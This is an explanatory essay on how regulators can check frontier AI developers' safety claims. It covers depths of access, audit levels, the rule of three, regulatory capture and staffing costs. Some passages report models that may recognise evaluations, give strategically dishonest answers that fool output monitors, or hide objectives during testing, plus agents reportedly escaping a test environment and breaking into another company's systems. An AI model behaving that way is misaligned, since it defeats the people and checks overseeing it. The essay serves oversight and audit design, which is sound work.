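# How governments can check AI developers' safety claims without depending on the developers

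## Safety claims, ways of checking them, and regulatory capture

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws often define the group by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

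When AI developers release a model, they usually publish statements about its safety, and governments, business customers and insurers act on them. To check whether such a statement is true, a public regulator needs people who can test the model, as well as access to the model and the company's records. Developers have most of the people and most of the access. The gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what the regulator can find out is called information asymmetry. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, regard some information asymmetry between industry and government as inherent. As an example of its effects, they note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not cover foundation models, the broad class that includes all frontier models.

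For a regulator, a safety claim is a developer's statement about what its model can do, how well the safeguards work, how the model behaves, or whether the company followed its own rules. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that shows why these statements are hard to check. Under that definition, "The model refuses 94 percent of the harmful prompts in this test" is a description, and becomes a safety claim once someone uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. The paper also finds that there is less disclosure for the more consequential claims. Researchers commonly share the code and test questions behind a routine benchmark score, while developers support the conclusions that justify a release with little more than a prose summary.

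### Depths of access

With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the answers, much as a customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this access, because it lets the tester observe the system itself rather than a description of it. But the tester can still miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sends 1,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

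Gray-box access adds some internal information, or versions of the model that the public cannot get. The tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The developer might supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or might let the tester fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies helpful-only versions as black-box access, because the tester still only sends queries. For regulators, it is more useful to classify access by whether the developer has to grant something special, which makes helpful-only versions gray-box.

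White-box access is full access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and to its internal workings as it runs. Testers with this access can look for internal signs of lying, for example, or alter the model's internal state to bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal.

Access to the model does not give evaluators the other information a company holds, such as its training methods, code, data, documentation, and the results of its own tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) calls access to this information "outside-the-box" access. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

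Developers have a serious reason to limit auditors' access to their systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that deeper access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A leak could also give the work to a competitor or a hostile state. Charnock and colleagues think technical measures can reduce most of this risk, for instance an interface that lets a tester examine the internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. But the developer would still host the tests, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also prevent the company from watching, since a company that learns the questions can train its next model to pass the test.

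### Five kinds of safety claim

**What the model can do.** In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview with a technical report and a risk assessment. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own evaluation. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and that the capability results rested largely on Anthropic's internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce those results. They chose this case because they found no disclosure that was more cooperative.

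A tester who gets a model to complete a dangerous task has proved that the model can do it, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a better prompt or better tools might have succeeded. A negative result is useful only if the tester tried about as hard as a determined attacker would, on a version of the model whose refusals do not hide its abilities. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what that takes: a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards off, fine-tuning, and regular talks with the company staff who know the model best. It also describes studies that compare people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, but they are slow. Even with all of this, AISI judged the science too immature to certify any system as safe.

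When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced extra protections meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing such a claim requires a sustained attempt to break the protections. The testers need the product as customers get it, a version with the filters off to show what the filters block, and ideally the filters' outputs and settings.

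The scoring can also mislead. A common measure is the share of attacks that succeed, but Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and others (2025) in which differences between systems often came from measurement choices rather than the quality of the attack. A regulator given two success rates may therefore be unable to compare them. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Panfilov and others (2025), who found that frontier models can produce strategically dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor in the study.

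Anthropic reported low rates of deception for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, worried that the model might have recognized the tests as tests, in which case the low rates would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Running more of the same queries cannot settle this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal evaluation reports and transcripts would help to distinguish good behavior from memorized answers or awareness of being tested. White-box access, which lets testers examine the model's internals, might also help if they can find signs there that the model has noticed the test. Records of what the model does in ordinary use would help too, but only the developer has them.

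Querying a model cannot show whether its developer followed its own safety policy. For example, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give outside reviewers a private version. To check whether Anthropic kept that promise for a given model, someone has to compare the unredacted report with the public one and judge whether each redaction was necessary. Checking other promises, such as a rule that certain tests must be completed before release, requires decision records, release checklists, and interviews with the staff involved. Interviews are needed because what staff do can differ from the written procedure.

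A developer's account of an incident is perhaps the hardest claim to check from outside, since the company often holds the only full record and decides whether anyone hears of the event. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state, and that the attackers had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work. To confirm that figure, an investigator would want the account logs and transcripts, the victims' own system records, and the reasoning behind the percentage, while the model's weights would be almost no help. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses to government as well as actual harms.

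An audit, as opposed to a single evaluation, examines several of these claims together against a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Length and main access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some documents | Glaring gaps, abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
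| 2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, logs, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of favorable results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

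In January 2026 they judged that only the first level was achievable immediately, at a very uncertain cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. They thought the second could follow within months. The audits available to regulators in practice therefore assume that the company is not actively lying, which is one of the things a skeptical public would most want checked.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The modern literature goes back largely to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state's power lets a company compel others in ways it could not alone. Stigler listed four things that industries seek: subsidies, control over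 the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Across 48 states, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less), and where roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

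Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since. The article has drawn much criticism. For its fiftieth anniversary, an essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, listed five weaknesses, starting with the claim that the article's most famous line goes too far.

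The more damaging objection is to the method. Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accordingly set a higher bar. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
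2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Motive does not satisfy the third condition. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

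The first condition is also awkward because people disagree about what the public interest is. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter offers a workable substitute, which is to infer the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This doesn't help where no statute covers an AI developer's safety claims, because there is then no statutory purpose from which a regulator could depart.

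Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and new rules. They describe two other forms that are relevant to AI. In corrosive capture, companies get rules or enforcement weakened, whereas Stigler had worried mostly about companies using rules to keep out competitors. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, possibly without noticing. A frontier developer could in principle gain from testing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford, or from an inspector who takes its word. Neither gain would be enough to establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

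A regulator can also lose control of its rulemaking when companies flood it with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied rulemaking in the United States, starting with pollution and toxics rules at the Environmental Protection Agency. The law requires the agency to consider everything it is sent and sets no limit on the volume, so a well-funded company can submit comments, technical annexes and petitions almost endlessly. Public interest groups run out of money and expertise and drop out, leaving the staff to face one well-informed party, which can also sue. Companies may also withhold information, but in Wagner's account flooding is the main mechanism, and it works even on officials who are determined to resist.

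Wagner adds that this can happen without anyone intending it, which conflicts with the third condition above. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the remedy. If capture requires intent, the natural response is to police conduct such as gifts, lobbying and promises of jobs. But if a regulator can lose control simply because developers know far more than it does, it can fail even when its officials are scrupulous and the companies have done nothing wrong. It seems best to keep "capture" for cases that meet something like Carpenter and Moss's test, and to call what Wagner describes "dependence". Capture takes much more proof than dependence on developers, which is common and fairly easy to document.

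### Why expertise and independence pull apart

Kolt and colleagues write that a government body receiving safety information from developers must keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the authority and resources to respond, and be independent. Expertise and independence are hard to combine in this field because people learn to test frontier models by working with them, and a few companies own those models. The paper is a mild example, since two of its authors were at Google DeepMind and its lead author did the work there. That does not make it wrong, and few people may have been better placed to write it.

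A regulator can get the knowledge it needs to check safety claims in several ways, each of which ties it to the industry. It can hire people from developers who know where the problems lie, but they may hold shares, have friends at the company, or hope to go back. It can train its own people, but the companies they inspect will then have a strong reason to hire them. It can use outside evaluators, but a developer often pays them or decides whether to admit them, and an evaluator that needs access again next year has a reason to soften its report. It can also delegate checking to the company's own employees or to private parties, who are the best informed inspectors but the least independent.

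A regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would be honest but easy to mislead, and Wagner's mechanism works best on such a regulator. Expertise protects against one kind of industry influence, because a skilled official can tell which of 10,000 pages matter and which test the company left out. But the same official is more likely to have absorbed the industry's way of thinking.

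Most proposals therefore keep relying on the same experts but try to reduce particular ties to industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, earn their income from several clients, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry in either direction. At their third level and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. However, cooling-off periods shrink an already small pool of qualified people, and audits that the company doesn't pay for need another source of funding.

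Five questions make these ties visible in any arrangement for checking developers' claims:

1. **Who does the testing?** It may be public employees, private evaluators, or the developer's own staff.
2. **What may they see?** The answer should match the claim. Deep access to a model is no help with a question about a meeting, and someone has to have the power to insist if the developer refuses.
3. **Who pays?** A payer who can also choose or dismiss the tester has more influence than one who pays a compulsory fee into a common fund.
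4. **Who can publish or block?** A right to remove trade secrets from a report can grow into a right to remove embarrassment, unless somebody else reviews the cuts.
5. **Who appoints the people in charge?** Whoever selects and removes the leadership can change the answers to the other four, and a government may be as tempted to use that power as an industry.

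## How much expertise a regulator needs: lessons from nine audited industries

Governments' experience inspecting other risky or technical industries gives some idea of who should check a frontier developer's claims and how many people the work takes. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American: civil aircraft certification, medical software approval, radio device authorization, audits of public companies' accounts, credit rating oversight, and three cybersecurity regimes, for nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

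### What decides who audits

The study splits every audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Governments do more of this work themselves where an industry has high "criticality", which combines four things:

- how much harm could fall on outsiders
- how uncertain the risks are
- how sensitive the information is that the auditor has to see
- how much it costs to verify what a company says

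In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government evaluates only the auditors themselves.

Independent auditing is worth its drawbacks where failures would do serious harm. Stein and colleagues would accept auditors chosen by the company only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized. Public agencies are more independent, and they can hold security clearances and legal powers to demand evidence, but they grow slowly. They cope best when they have few companies to inspect, whereas no agency could test every radio device itself.

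For advanced AI, the study recommends that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks such as those to national security. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. The study also suggests that the public testing team might include senior representatives of the developer, which would bring back some of the dependence public testing is meant to avoid.

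The nine cases are weak evidence for a general rule about how much expertise a regulator needs. The study scored the industries using proxies, such as the number of pages of international standards for uncertainty and the invasiveness of the test procedure for verification cost. On a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and radio devices 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, a range too wide to settle whether it is more like a defense contractor's network or a nuclear plant. The study also describes only how regimes divide the work and did not measure whether they succeed.

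### Why the study says "hundreds"

The staffing estimate for each American agency is the number of people who do audit work there, divided by the industry's revenue and multiplied by $25 billion, the paper's figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. The estimates exclude defense contractors, for which the paper has no full staff count, and the European platform regime.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical share |
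|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

The paper concludes that a jurisdiction the size of the United States will need hundreds of public auditors if AI stays as critical and concentrated as the industries at the top of the table. The auditors would also need to get information on demand, as inspectors do in nuclear power, aviation and medical devices. Power grid and accounting regulators, by contrast, get it only when they suspect a problem.

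The nuclear figure deserves little weight because it divides staff by the market for nuclear plants' cybersecurity, about $0.36 billion, rather than by the plants' revenue. The study's appendix also lists 36 staff for that market, which makes 100 per billion dollars, but prints 67. Aviation and medical devices are better guides, and they imply roughly 160 to 720 people. Even those figures often rest on guesses, such as dividing a department's headcount evenly among its listed tasks. The study also acknowledges that revenue is a poor measure of how much auditing an industry needs. If AI revenue doubled, its method would double the staffing estimate, even if the number of models to test stayed the same.

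Eleven experts, three of them at AI companies, also estimated how many people it takes to audit one model. If the risks prove serious, they estimated, expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model, would take 10 to 100 people a month. They gave the same range for white-box tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies, for studies of how people interact with the model, and for studies of its wider effects on society. They estimated that a simple benchmark takes one to three people one week. The four larger tasks add up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an agency that tested ten models a year would need about 30 to 330 people for them. That range is too wide to plan with, but it overlaps with the figures from other industries.

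Some existing efforts to check AI developers are much smaller. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses that number to argue that the EU AI Office, which has to cover far more, is understaffed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers worked on it for six days at OpenAI's offices.

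### Checking a claim of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer says that its safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence, a regulator needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and 3/n is 1 in 10,000 when n is 30,000.

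Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns against calling a technique safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

An honest developer can easily fail this test. If the safeguard's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as claimed, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 600,000. A regulator could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials.

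Someone must also decide which answers count as failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. At two minutes per answer, experts would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 answers. An automated grader would take less of the experts' time, but if it misses half of the dangerous answers, the regulator needs 60,000 trials for the same assurance.

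The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 300 requests and rewords each one 100 times, and rewordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the bound is about 1 in 100.

### When attackers search for weak points

A safeguard's failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives, and attackers choose which requests to send. If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 random attempts, an attacker who automates 30,000 varied attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from near misses would probably need far fewer. Either attacker can then reuse or publish the wording that worked. For anyone who has that wording, the failure rate may be close to 100 percent, even though the average over all requests is still very low.

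A regulator should care less about the average rate than about how much effort it takes to break the safeguard. It can report, for example, that four specialists with a month, a given level of access and a given number of queries failed to break it. That is useful, but it doesn't show how much a cleverer team could do.

This kind of testing takes specialists in inventing attacks, engineers who can automate the search, and biologists or chemists who can tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. It also takes more computing power. Each step of an automated search may use one model to write the attack, the target model to answer it, and another to grade the answer. At three calls per attempt, making 1,000 attempts at each of 300 dangerous goals would take 900,000 model calls, compared with 60,000 for the simple test with an automated grader. The regulator would have to repeat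 much of this whenever the developer changed the model or its filters.

### Can tests of behavior support the claims?

When a safeguard fails, testers can see the model's answer, but a model might also have a dangerous tendency that it conceals during tests. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioral tests cannot rule this out, however well people run them. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model without one.

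They accept behavioral tests for claims about bias or robustness, and for showing that a model has some ability. They object to using these tests to show that a model has no hidden objectives, isn't deceptive, or shows no early signs of loss of control. They call a claim "fragile", even if it is true, when outsiders can't reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

To show that governments rely on safety claims, one paper examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. It compared the access needed to check each one's claims with the access outside evaluators usually get. The evaluators never had enough access to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, came closest because it mostly sticks to properties that behavioral tests can measure. More testing of the usual kind would not close the gap, according to the paper. By its count, UK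 AISI evaluated over 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, but the published results mostly describe behavior.

The paper's claim about what laws demand is weaker than its title suggests. By the paper's account, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The demand for proof that a model has no hidden objectives is an interpretation, based on an "implicit technical assumption" that the paper attributes to the law. Only four of the paper's 21 entries were checked against the legal texts. These laws seem to require disclosure, which officials and the public may then mistake for proof. One of the paper's proposals, that legal texts state what behavioral tests can and can't establish, would help prevent that mistake.

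The logical argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but a real model might slip. If models with hidden objectives revealed them in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations, 3,000 conversations without a slip would be good evidence, by the rule of three, that a model had no hidden objective. Nobody knows the actual rate, however, and a model that recognizes tests may never slip. Clean test results are therefore some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but a regulator cannot say how strong that evidence is.

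### What deeper access adds

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary testing that developers already allow:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognize something, such as lying, from the model's internal activations
- activation patching, which swaps part of the model's internal state for the state from another input, to find the components that cause a behavior
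- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the safeguard

An outside verifier would repeat all three inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and would publish the result even if the claim failed. Neither the developer nor a verifier working for a client should set the passing scores, so the proposal calls for minimum thresholds that no contract can lower. For the probe, the minimum is an AUROC of 0.95, which means a 95% chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 0.5. The threshold comes from an earlier experiment in which probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic cases of deception.

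In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published results that bear directly on this plan. They trained probes on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using lies the models had been instructed to tell. The probes' average score was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie, with full access and the most data, but 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made results on unfamiliar kinds of lie worse, probably because the probes were fitted too closely to the lies used in training.

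A probe could therefore clear the 0.95 threshold and still miss the deception that a regulator most wants to find. The verifier would have to test it on kinds of lies that the probe's builders had never used. Better probes may exist, and the lies that researchers prompted in open models in this experiment may differ from a frontier model's long-term concealment of a goal. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a high probe score as proof of honesty.

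The same experiment suggests that a regulator could sometimes ask for less than full white-box access. Nearly all the benefit for detecting familiar lies came from the one internal layer closest to the model's output. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But what a regulator should request depends on the claim it is checking. In tests on small classifiers, internal access mattered most for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger analysis model helped more than internal access did.

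Deeper access can reveal some concealment, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, because a probe finds only what someone has trained it to detect. Seth and Sankarapu think current enclaves can handle probes and small-scale patching on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models above 405 billion. They concede that internal evidence could become another fragile form of assurance. If their pilot fails, they recommend that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

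### Paying for the experts

People who can do this work are expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Stein and colleagues earlier used job-site averages of $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep learning engineer, which are probably closer to the pay of an ordinary engineer than to that of the engineers frontier developers compete to hire. The General Schedule, the main pay scale for US federal staff, had a ceiling of $195,200 in 2025.

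The nine-regime study recommends combining public funds with industry fees but gives no budget, though these figures allow a rough estimate. A body of 300 people, 70 percent of them technical, would have 210 engineers. Paying them would cost $210 million a year at Thomas's figure and about $41 million at the federal ceiling, before any spending on computing. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US testing center CAISSI, planned in June 2026 to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million if Congress agreed. The full $28 million would pay for 28 engineers at Thomas's figure.

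Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. According to NIST, CAISI also employs only US citizens, which shrinks the pool further.

The most direct remedy is to pay more. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes using existing powers to raise technical salaries and hiring more people through the "excepted service", which bypasses the usual competitive process. These employees work only for the government, so this option has the fewest conflicts of interest. But a modest raise leaves most of the pay gap, and inspectors may still hope for a job at the company they inspect. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, and partly for that reason prefers a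 private body funded by the industry. That would solve the pay problem, but the body would depend on the industry for its money. He would collect the money from computing providers rather than directly from developers, to weaken any one developer's hold over the body.

An agency can also recruit people who have worked at a developer and will accept lower pay, though they may keep ties to their old employer. Such appointments can be reversed. In April 2026, the Commerce Department dropped a former Anthropic researcher it had picked to direct the testing center and chose someone else, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

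Under a secondment, a company lends an employee for a limited time. Thomas would use secondments on the committees that draft technical rules and leave testing and audits to permanent staff. Company employees then wouldn't test or audit their own employer, but they could still help write the rules it must follow. The America First Policy Institute's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" raises a similar conflict of interest, since its members would do government work while keeping their private careers. A reservist from one developer might end up examining a competitor's secrets.

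Governments can also bring in contractors and outside researchers, who aren't on the government pay scale. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits alongside ordinary hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department. Such a center would depend on its government sponsor, while a commercial contractor may also want business from the developers it tests. Stein and colleagues note that even government-appointed auditors often have such conflicts because they do consulting work on the side. They add that auditors learn a lot from their access and don't always share it, and recommend giving the public body a right to information from auditors as well as developers.

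## How AI companies influence the rules: two studies

Even a regulator with plenty of experts can check only what the law allows, and AI companies influence that law. Two groups of researchers have studied this influence, one by interviewing policy experts and the other by searching news reports for examples.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Like Carpenter and Moss, they count industry influence as capture only if it led to a policy against the public interest, so failed lobbying doesn't qualify.

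Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exempting particular companies, shifting duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models, and letting the industry regulate itself. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

A few interviewees worried more about enforcement. One described how Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. This interviewee said technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because officials neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to act. If that is right, the companies escaped the rules without having to influence anyone, and a better-staffed regulator might have stopped them.

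The researchers also asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials, host dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release only the flattering part |
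| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content, co-host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give to campaigns, offer speaking engagements |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more than they can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of standards bodies |

Companies can set the agenda simply by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or by publishing voluntary safety policies. Interviewees worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would become the starting point for legislation, so that companies would in effect draft the rules they later had to follow. Yew and Judge (2025) make a similar argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* about technical methods, including evaluations and alignment techniques,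 which they regard as tools of legal influence as well as safety measures.

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. The staffer also thought that congressional offices with more technical staff, some of whom companies help to fund, were less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could mean that the technical staff spot bad proposals or that they bring in the industry's assumptions, and the interview isn't enough to tell which.

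Information management matters most for checking safety claims. One interviewee gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about its earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, which is central to Wagner's account of American pollution rules. Perhaps companies had little opportunity to overload regulators with information, since the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

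The counts summarize the opinions of a small group that the researchers picked partly through referrals. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the list probably influenced their answers. The interviews took place before most of the laws, lobbying and election spending of 2025 and 2026. One interviewee said developers weren't trying to keep out competitors because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully, a reason that no longer holds. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that they had.

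Their first remedy is more technical capacity in government and civil society, including full funding for NIST. They also want:

- independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors
- tighter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and better reviews of conflicts of interest
- a role for civil society before officials have drafted a proposal
- reporting requirements that let regulators verify what companies tell them

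Wei and colleagues call these ideas preliminary. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules alone would curb industry influence, and many thought that little could be done directly about cultural capture.

### What 100 news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, built a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The list has five categories:

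- **Direct influence on policy** (4 mechanisms), such as lobbying and private meetings
- **Conflicting involvement** (3), such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
- **Market influence** (4), such as using a dominant position to set standards
- **Elusion of law** (6), such as disregarding existing laws or retaliating against whistleblowers
- **Epistemic and discourse influence** (10), such as hyping a technology, playing down its risks, or persuading governments to repeat the industry's framing

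The 100 articles studied came from two sources. Seven researchers had met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and drew 25 articles at random from 100 they had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A search returned 24,629 results. Keeping only Reuters stories with relevant words in the title left 683, and a check of the titles left 181, from which the researchers sampled 75. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as stories from around these events, but only the Reuters stories were.

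The reported total of 249 instances is the sum of 79 in the researchers' own collection and 170 in the Reuters sample. An instance is a mechanism that the researchers identified in one article. Two articles about the same lobbying campaign could therefore add two to the total, so 249 is not the number of separate attempts to change a rule.

The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence. Elusion of law came next, with companies disregarding existing laws in 17 percent of the articles and misinterpreting them in 14 percent. Many of these cases concern antitrust, privacy, copyright or labor law. A company that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking the law, but it isn't influencing a regulator by doing so, so much of this category falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

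The results also depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters sample. For job moves between government and industry, the figures were 24 percent and 5 percent. The labels were hard to apply, too. Two people read each article independently, and the mechanisms they chose were identical for 21 of the 100 articles and partly the same for 44, with none in common for the other 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. That is a reasonable method, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

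News articles can establish that reporters found evidence of a meeting, a job move or a lawsuit, and a set of articles can show the range of tactics worth investigating. They are a poor guide to how often companies use each tactic. Legal disputes may rank so high in this study partly because court cases are public, while private meetings usually aren't. The list also has no label for industry advice that improved a rule, so the study could not have found any.

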